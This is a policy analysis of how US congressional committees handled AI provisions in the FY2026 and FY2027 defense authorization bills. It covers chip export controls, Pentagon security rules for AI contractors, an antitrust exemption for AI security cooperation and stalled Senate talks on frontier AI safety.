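The Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence (GAIN AI) Act would have made chipmakers offer advanced AI chips to American customers before selling them to China and other countries under US arms embargoes. Its sponsor was Jim Banks, a Republican on the Banking Committee, which oversees export controls. Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025) reports that Wicker included it in his manager's amendment, and the Senate passed it with the defense bill in October. The House bill had no equivalent. A similar proposal by John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi never got a House floor vote, according to Mondaq.

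Nvidia, the largest maker of advanced AI chips, said the measure was unnecessary because the company did not deprive American customers to serve foreign ones. Critics also expected licensing paperwork to delay deliveries at home and abroad, as CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* argues. Microsoft and Amazon, which buy Nvidia's chips in large numbers, supported the bill.

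Sacks had asked Senate Republicans in September to drop GAIN AI. White House officials were lobbying Congress against it by November 20, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, came to Washington on December 3 and spoke to reporters outside the House speaker's office. Negotiators left the measure out that week, which Transport Topics' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* described as a major win for the company.

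The Banking Committee's part is less clear. Warren, its ranking member, supported GAIN AI. The Senate Banking Committee's *Year in Review* (2025) lists three priorities that the chair, Tim Scott, secured in the NDAA: reviews of foreign land purchases near military bases, an extension of the Defense Production Act, and limits on American investment in Chinese technology. GAIN AI's absence from the list suggests that it was not a priority for him, but is weak evidence that he refused consent. News accounts attributed the defeat to Nvidia and the White House.

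Like GAIN AI, the investment limits fell under the Banking Committee's jurisdiction and were in the Senate's bill but not the House's, as Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025) reported, yet they became law. Scott had co-sponsored them. The final version lets the Treasury prohibit some investments in Chinese AI, chips and other sensitive technologies, and require notice of others. It also authorizes $150 million a year for two years to run the program, according to Kraus. GAIN AI's absence from the House bill therefore cannot by itself explain why it failed. Opposition from the president and the main company affected is a better explanation.

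Banks later said the administration had adopted GAIN AI's main principles in a January 2026 rule on exports of Nvidia's H200 chip. He also backed a successor, the AI OVERWATCH Act, which his office said would write that rule into law (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026).

### The cyber information-sharing law

The FY2026 NDAA also did not renew the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which set up a voluntary process for companies and federal agencies to share signs of cyberattacks and ways to stop them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), a spending law had extended the act until January 30, 2026, when it expired. Congress was still considering renewal that April.

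HSGAC handles domestic cybersecurity, so under the four-corners custom its chair, Rand Paul, could have kept a renewal out of the NDAA by withholding consent. But negotiators may instead have left it out because they preferred to use a spending bill or could not agree on terms. The omission is therefore weaker evidence of a committee veto than the exclusion of the moratorium, for which Rogers publicly gave his reason.

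### Security rules for the Pentagon's AI suppliers

Section 1513 of the same act requires the secretary of defense to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for companies that supply the Pentagon with AI, and then to make those companies follow it. The text is in AGORA, an archive of AI laws, as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025).

A company is covered if it has a contract or other agreement with the Pentagon to develop, deploy, store or host AI that the Pentagon has acquired. That can include a cloud provider as well as the model's developer. The protected material includes model weights, source code, training data, the details of algorithms and the software used to evaluate a system. The framework must address:

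- insider threats and staff training;
- supply-chain risks, such as counterfeit parts and poisoned data, meaning training data that an attacker has corrupted;
- tampering by adversaries;
- accidental exposure or theft of systems and data;
- continuous monitoring and the reporting of incidents.

Requirements must be proportional to the harm that theft or tampering could do. The Pentagon must give priority to the most capable systems, which are likely to interest the most skilled attackers. The strictest tier must give these systems protection similar to that of national security systems, the government networks used for intelligence, military command and weapons. This part of the act is the closest to a security rule for frontier AI.

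The framework binds companies only through purchasing rules. The secretary must amend the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement, the Pentagon's additions to the government's general contracting rules, or "take other similar action". Where feasible, the framework must build on the existing Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification program, which assesses contractors that handle certain regulated data. Mondaq's *CMMC for AI* notes that the Pentagon finalized that program in autumn 2025 and expects to apply it across the defense industry.

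Section 1513 largely leaves it to the Pentagon to decide how strict the rules will be. Officials must tailor them narrowly to each contractor's work and weigh the security benefits against any slowdown in AI development. They must also try to work with industry and universities. The only fixed deadline is for a status update, which is due to the congressional defense committees within 180 days. The framework must include its own timetable, but the act sets no date for finishing the framework or changing contracts.

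Section 1513 imposes no duties on developers that sell only to private customers. It also does not regulate which models a Pentagon supplier releases to the public, or require tests of whether customers could use them to cause harm. If the supplier trains a separate model that the Pentagon never acquires, the definition does not cover that model's weights.

It is harder to tell what the rules cover when a company sells the same model to the Pentagon and the public. The definition includes the weights and other components of the acquired system, and thieves could copy the same model from any server that holds it. Effective rules might therefore have to cover the developer's ordinary computing sites, but the instruction to tailor requirements narrowly could support a rule limited to the Pentagon's own copy. The eventual contract language will have to specify which sites are covered.

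Coverage under section 1513 also depends on whether a company works for the Pentagon. The Pentagon and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had a dispute over contract terms in February 2026. A developer that stopped working for the Pentagon would no longer fit the section's definition of a covered company, however capable its models were.

### The other AI provisions

Section 1512 concerns the Pentagon's own security. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), the department had 180 days to adopt a policy against threats such as model theft, tampering and hidden instructions in the material an AI system reads. It also had to review its practices and report gaps, including risks from AI software that employees use without permission, to the two armed services committees.

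Section 1535 creates an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee to prepare the Pentagon for AI more advanced than any existing system, including artificial general intelligence (AGI). The act does not define AGI, though an earlier draft described it as AI that could match or exceed human intelligence in most cognitive tasks. The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs jointly lead the committee, which has no power over private developers. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) lists the committee's duties, which include forecasting AI progress, studying adversaries' plans, and proposing ways for commanders to override AI systems.

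In the act's intelligence provisions, section 6601 adds to the work of the NSA's AI Security Center, which the previous year's NDAA had put into law. The NSA must write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025), it may work with private companies only "on a voluntary basis". Other sections require testing standards for AI in the intelligence agencies and require the agencies to remove software made by DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, from their systems.

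| Section | Who must act | Deadlines | Effect on private developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1512 | Pentagon | Policy by June 16, 2026; report by August 31, 2026 | None directly |
| 1513 | Pentagon | Status update by June 16, 2026; none for the framework | Binding on AI contractors once in contracts |
| 1533 | Pentagon assessment team | Framework by June 1, 2027; major systems assessed by January 1, 2028 | Affects which models the Pentagon buys |
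| 1535 | Steering Committee | Established by April 1, 2026; report by January 31, 2027 | None directly |
| 6601 | NSA | None | Voluntary guidance |

These provisions stayed within the jurisdictions of the armed services and intelligence committees. None needed Cruz's consent, although sections 1513 and 6601 both concern the theft of model weights, which Senate Commerce could address for the whole industry. Senate Commerce also does not receive the Pentagon's update on section 1513.

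### Implementation in 2026

As of June 30, 2026, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public material showing whether the Pentagon had set up the Steering Committee, which was due by April 1, or whether it had met. The Pentagon did not have to announce either step. In March, Banks had asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth for a staff briefing on the committee within 60 days. The act gives the committee no dedicated staff or budget. It requires only quarterly meetings, so the committee might meet three or four times before its report is due. The unclassified part of that report must be public.

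Analysts disagree about how seriously the Pentagon will take section 1513. Basumallik and colleagues expect the department to favor speed when it weighs costs against benefits, citing the line "speed wins" in Hegseth's AI strategy memo of January 9, 2026. Kraus thinks the Pentagon and Congress agree on cybersecurity, because Hegseth includes secure use in his definition of responsible AI. Both could be right if the department secures its own networks thoroughly but requires less of its suppliers.

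Trump increased the pressure for speed in a national security memorandum on June 5, 2026. He gave Hegseth and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until early October, to revise their purchasing procedures so that they could rapidly adopt the most advanced models from several companies. Since section 1513 sets no deadline for its contract rules, the Pentagon could buy those models before the rules are ready.

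## 2026: chip controls, an antitrust exemption and a stalled AI safety bill

In 2026 some senators tried to attach AI proposals to the FY2027 NDAA, while others negotiated a separate bill on the safety of frontier models. By early December congressional leaders had agreed to include new limits on chip exports in the defense bill. Negotiations over the safety bill had stalled in September.

### SASC's limits on military AI

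SASC did not need another committee's consent for the bill's rules on how the armed forces use AI. S. 4784, the version it approved in June, would forbid the military from using AI to make any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Commanders and operators would also have to keep "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

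A Pentagon directive already requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over autonomous weapons but does not clearly define the phrase. SASC's more specific text would require that operators be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control if it fails, and that the system keep records of how it selected targets. The Pentagon's office for operational testing would check that weapons behave as expected against adversaries who adapt, which could be difficult because the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. The bill would also create a repository of data on system failures, unintended behavior and near misses.

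Most of this language came from a bill that Jack Reed, SASC's ranking member, and Chris Coons introduced on June 8, two days before the committee finished its markup. The Republican majority accepted it into the committee's draft. The draft also includes much of a proposal by Mark Kelly. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Kelly aimed to keep humans in authority over lethal force.

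SASC left out Democratic Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association found the committee's protections against domestic surveillance less specific than those in other Democratic bills. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI. Because the rules bind the Pentagon, they would affect private developers only through the systems it buys.

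### Three chip bills

After negotiators dropped his GAIN AI Act from the previous year's NDAA, Jim Banks returned in 2026 with broader support. He and Elizabeth Warren led a group of senators who wanted three export-control bills in the FY2027 NDAA. All three were in the manager's amendment by mid-July, according to a news report republished by the Office of Senator Banks as *Tech* (2026). The Banking Committee, on which both senators sit, has jurisdiction over export controls.

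The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of the most advanced AI chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell line, to China and other "countries of concern" for 18 months, down from two years in an earlier version. Each export of less advanced chips would need its own license. Before approving one, the Commerce Department would have to certify to Congress that the sale would not reduce American supply or let unauthorized users reach the chips remotely, according to *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Congress would have 30 days to block a license. The December version also covers Chinese companies that use advanced chips remotely in data centers outside China.

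The Chip Security Act deals with smuggling. According to Faisal, it would require the Commerce Department to make companies either track where their advanced chips go after export or monitor inventories of them.

The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China by companies such as ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan, and give their governments 150 days to align their own export controls with American ones. A stricter version would have banned ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but negotiators softened the bill to allow servicing with American permission.

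The House Foreign Affairs Committee, which handles export controls, had already advanced versions of all three bills with bipartisan support, so Senate negotiators were not asking the House to accept something new. GAIN AI did not have this advantage in 2025.

The administration had taken no public position on AI OVERWATCH by mid-July. Banks presented the bill as a way to write President Trump's existing restrictions into law, which made it harder for the White House to oppose. But a statute would prevent Trump from relaxing those restrictions in a deal with China. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats were pressing Trump on chip exports when he met Xi Jinping in September.

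### From the failed vote to Scott's consent

A dispute unrelated to AI then held up the chip bills. The Senate failed to take up the defense bill on July 14, as Democrats objected to the war in Iran and the bill's cost. Without debate on the bill, senators could not adopt the manager's amendment.

The House passed its own version on July 22 by 216–212, mostly on party lines. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reports that House Republicans also arranged to attach the SAVE America Act, which would tighten voter identification rules, before sending the bill to the Senate. Trump had said he would sign no other legislation until he received the voting measure, but Senate Republican leaders said they did not have the votes to pass it.

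House and Senate leaders eventually agreed to include the three chip bills in the final NDAA. Faisal reports that Banking Committee chair Tim Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed. He gave it on December 3. Politico, quoted by Political Wire, called his approval "a significant endorsement" and said it was the first time Scott had signaled support for the bills.

This is good evidence that the four-corners custom still mattered, because the leaders of both chambers had agreed but were waiting for one committee chair. It is weaker evidence about how much Scott could have resisted, because a refusal would have put him against those leaders, Warren and several Republican colleagues.

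Nvidia also had less to lose than in 2025. It had told investors to expect no revenue from China and had stopped selling its licensed H200 chips there. Sales of less advanced chips still brought in $2.4 billion in the previous quarter, however. On November 30 the company said it would require some cloud customers outside the United States to use software that can track its processors.

Scott consented shortly before opening a hearing with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Huang acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. Banks said the company had spent $5 million lobbying against GAIN AI and asked how it could now support his legislation. Huang said he did not recall a comment that Banks attributed to him.

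On December 4, Faisal, citing Bloomberg, wrote that negotiators could release the final defense bill that week. Its terms could still change before its release. IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) reported on December 7 that Banks was still urging the Senate to pass the chip controls. Both chambers would still have to pass the bill and send it to Trump.

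### The antitrust exemption

Another proposal for the defense bill would let AI companies work together on security without breaking antitrust law. Competitors who share information and agree on a common response risk being accused of collusion. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defense legislation earlier that year.

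Banks and Adam Schiff introduced the idea as a separate bill, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, on July 23. That was nine days after the Senate failed to take up the NDAA. According to the Office of Senator Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), the bill would protect developers who cooperate in good faith against:

- theft or misuse of American models by foreign adversaries;
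- cyberattacks on frontier AI systems;
- AI-enabled chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats;
- loss of operational control over an advanced AI system.

The first item includes distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy its abilities cheaply. Banks's office cited reports that Chinese actors had used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect millions of responses from American models. Distillation does not require stealing a model's weights, so physical security at data centers would not stop it.

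The exemption would not cover price-fixing, boycotts, dividing up markets or other anticompetitive conduct. Its supporters included Google; Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety; and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Encode's co-director, Sunny Gandhi, argued that companies able to coordinate legally would "lose the excuse for staying silent" about threats. The bill would allow companies to share information but not require them to.

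The antitrust exemption was not among the AI measures in the December agreement that Faisal described. Antitrust law belongs to the Judiciary Committee, where Schiff, one of the exemption's two sponsors, sits. Under the four-corners custom, any of Judiciary's leaders in either chamber could have kept the exemption out. But the failed vote in July could also explain its absence, since it stopped senators from adding anything to the bill on the floor, so the absence is weak evidence of a Judiciary objection.

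### The Senate talks on frontier AI safety

Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce chair Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat on Cruz's committee, led the year's most ambitious Senate negotiations, which were over a separate law for companies that build frontier models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays Reuters' account of the terms, which came from two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks.

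The proposal would give developers a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to build their models so as to avoid catastrophes. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, although a company could challenge the decision in federal court. Federal rules would displace state AI laws.

The proposal would cover the most advanced models whether or not their developers sold to the government, unlike the FY2026 NDAA's security framework for the Pentagon's AI suppliers. It also went much further than the Future of AI Innovation Act, which Cruz had opposed in 2024.

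The senators were considering a large role for the Commerce Department, which the Senate Commerce Committee oversees. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that they were debating whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were meeting the duty of care. They disagreed mainly over who would test the models. Klobuchar said any agreement had to require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models.

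Cruz had canceled a markup planned for before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety legislation. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks were at a standstill by September 29. Cruz told them that "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill" and that any markup would have to wait until after the election. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Trump's opposition to regulation was another obstacle.

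This deadlock arose because Cruz and Klobuchar disagreed about the policy and Cruz, who chaired Senate Commerce, controlled the committee's schedule. The division of committees did not cause it, since the subject clearly belonged to Commerce and Cruz was in the negotiations.

Committee rules could still have mattered later, because Cruz and Klobuchar would also have needed the consent of Maria Cantwell, the ranking member of Senate Commerce, to add any bill they agreed on to the NDAA. Cantwell released her own framework for AI law on October 7, which also included a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

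Cruz also blocked a Democratic bill for an AI Safety Board, which provided for access to models 45 days before their release. He was willing to negotiate over giving the government power to stop a release. The harder questions were who would run the tests and whether Congress would override state laws in return.

A House draft, the Great American AI Act, offered one possible compromise. It would put CAISI into law, require audits and preempt state AI laws for three years. CAISI is a federal testing body similar to the one Cantwell tried to establish in 2024, and the preemption is a shorter version of what Cruz wanted in 2025. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* presented the bill as bipartisan. In the Senate, both the testing body and preemption would fall mainly to Senate Commerce.

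The table lists the Senate's proposals by the committee responsible for their subject.

| Proposal | Committee | Who would be in charge | Last reported position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on military AI | SASC | Pentagon | In SASC's bill since June |
| AI OVERWATCH, MATCH and Chip Security Acts | Banking | Commerce Department | Scott consented on December 3 |
| Antitrust exemption | Judiciary | Companies, voluntarily | Not among the measures reported in the December deal |
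| Duty of care and power to block models | Senate Commerce | Commerce secretary, in one version | Talks stalled by September 29 |
| AI Safety Board | Senate Commerce | The new board | Blocked by Cruz |

Neither Senate Intelligence nor HSGAC was formally responsible for any of these proposals. Tom Cotton, who chairs Senate Intelligence, still influenced the defense bill, which Banks said included export-control legislation from Cotton and other senators. Those measures needed approval from the Banking Committee, not Senate Intelligence.

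On July 14 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a project in HSGAC's area of domestic cybersecurity. It is a clearinghouse where government and industry would collect reports of cyber threats and send warnings and software fixes to operators of critical infrastructure. The project was partly a response to AI systems' growing ability to break through cyber defenses. It could help companies respond to attacks, but it does not set security rules for the developers of those systems.

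### A new majority and a proposed AI committee

Senator John Hickenlooper wrote in a letter that Democrats won control of the Senate in November and could hold as many as 56 seats from January 2027 (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). When a party wins a majority, its senior member on each committee usually becomes chair, which puts Reed in line to chair SASC, Cantwell Senate Commerce, Mark Warner Senate Intelligence and Warren Banking. Gary Peters did not run for reelection, so HSGAC will need a different Democratic chair.

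The change matters most for a separate AI safety bill. Cantwell could schedule hearings and a markup without Cruz's approval, and a Democratic majority on the committee could send the bill to the full Senate. Even with 56 seats, Democrats would need at least four Republicans to reach the 60 votes for cloture, and Trump could still veto the bill.

The new majority would have less effect on riders, because under the four-corners custom Cruz would keep his veto if he became the ranking member of Senate Commerce. The chip bills would probably survive a delay better than the safety proposals would have under the old majority. If Congress did not pass the chip bills before its term ended in early January, their sponsors would have to reintroduce them, but Warren supports all three.

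Some Democrats also want a new committee. On September 29 Ben Ray Luján called for a bipartisan select committee on AI (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Ruben Gallego had already proposed a similar committee, which would hold hearings on national security and examine AI's effects on workers, children, privacy, elections, critical infrastructure and energy, according to the Office of Senator Gallego.

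Hickenlooper took up the idea on November 19 in his letter to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen about the majority leader race. He asked for a "day-one plan" to support outside testing of AI models, address cyber and biological risks and hold companies accountable. He also suggested considering a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable versions of themselves. The Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) described a wider debate among Senate Democrats about how to pass safeguards quickly.

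Hickenlooper left the proposed committee's powers vague. He wanted it to have enough "power and resources" to help the Senate keep up with AI, but said it could "complement the work of our other relevant committees". Under that wording, Cantwell, Reed and the other incoming chairs could keep their jurisdictions. Both Hickenlooper and Luján sit on Senate Commerce, which would lose the most if a new panel took over civilian AI.

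The effect would depend on whether the Senate let the new committee receive and report bills, as it did for Senate Intelligence in 1976. A committee limited to hearings and studies could draw attention to a proposal, but a bill on frontier AI would still go to Senate Commerce. If the new committee got legislative powers, the Senate would have to decide whether that committee would replace the existing ones on AI or share the subject with them. Sharing could make riders harder to pass, because the new committee's chair and ranking member might also expect to be asked for their consent.
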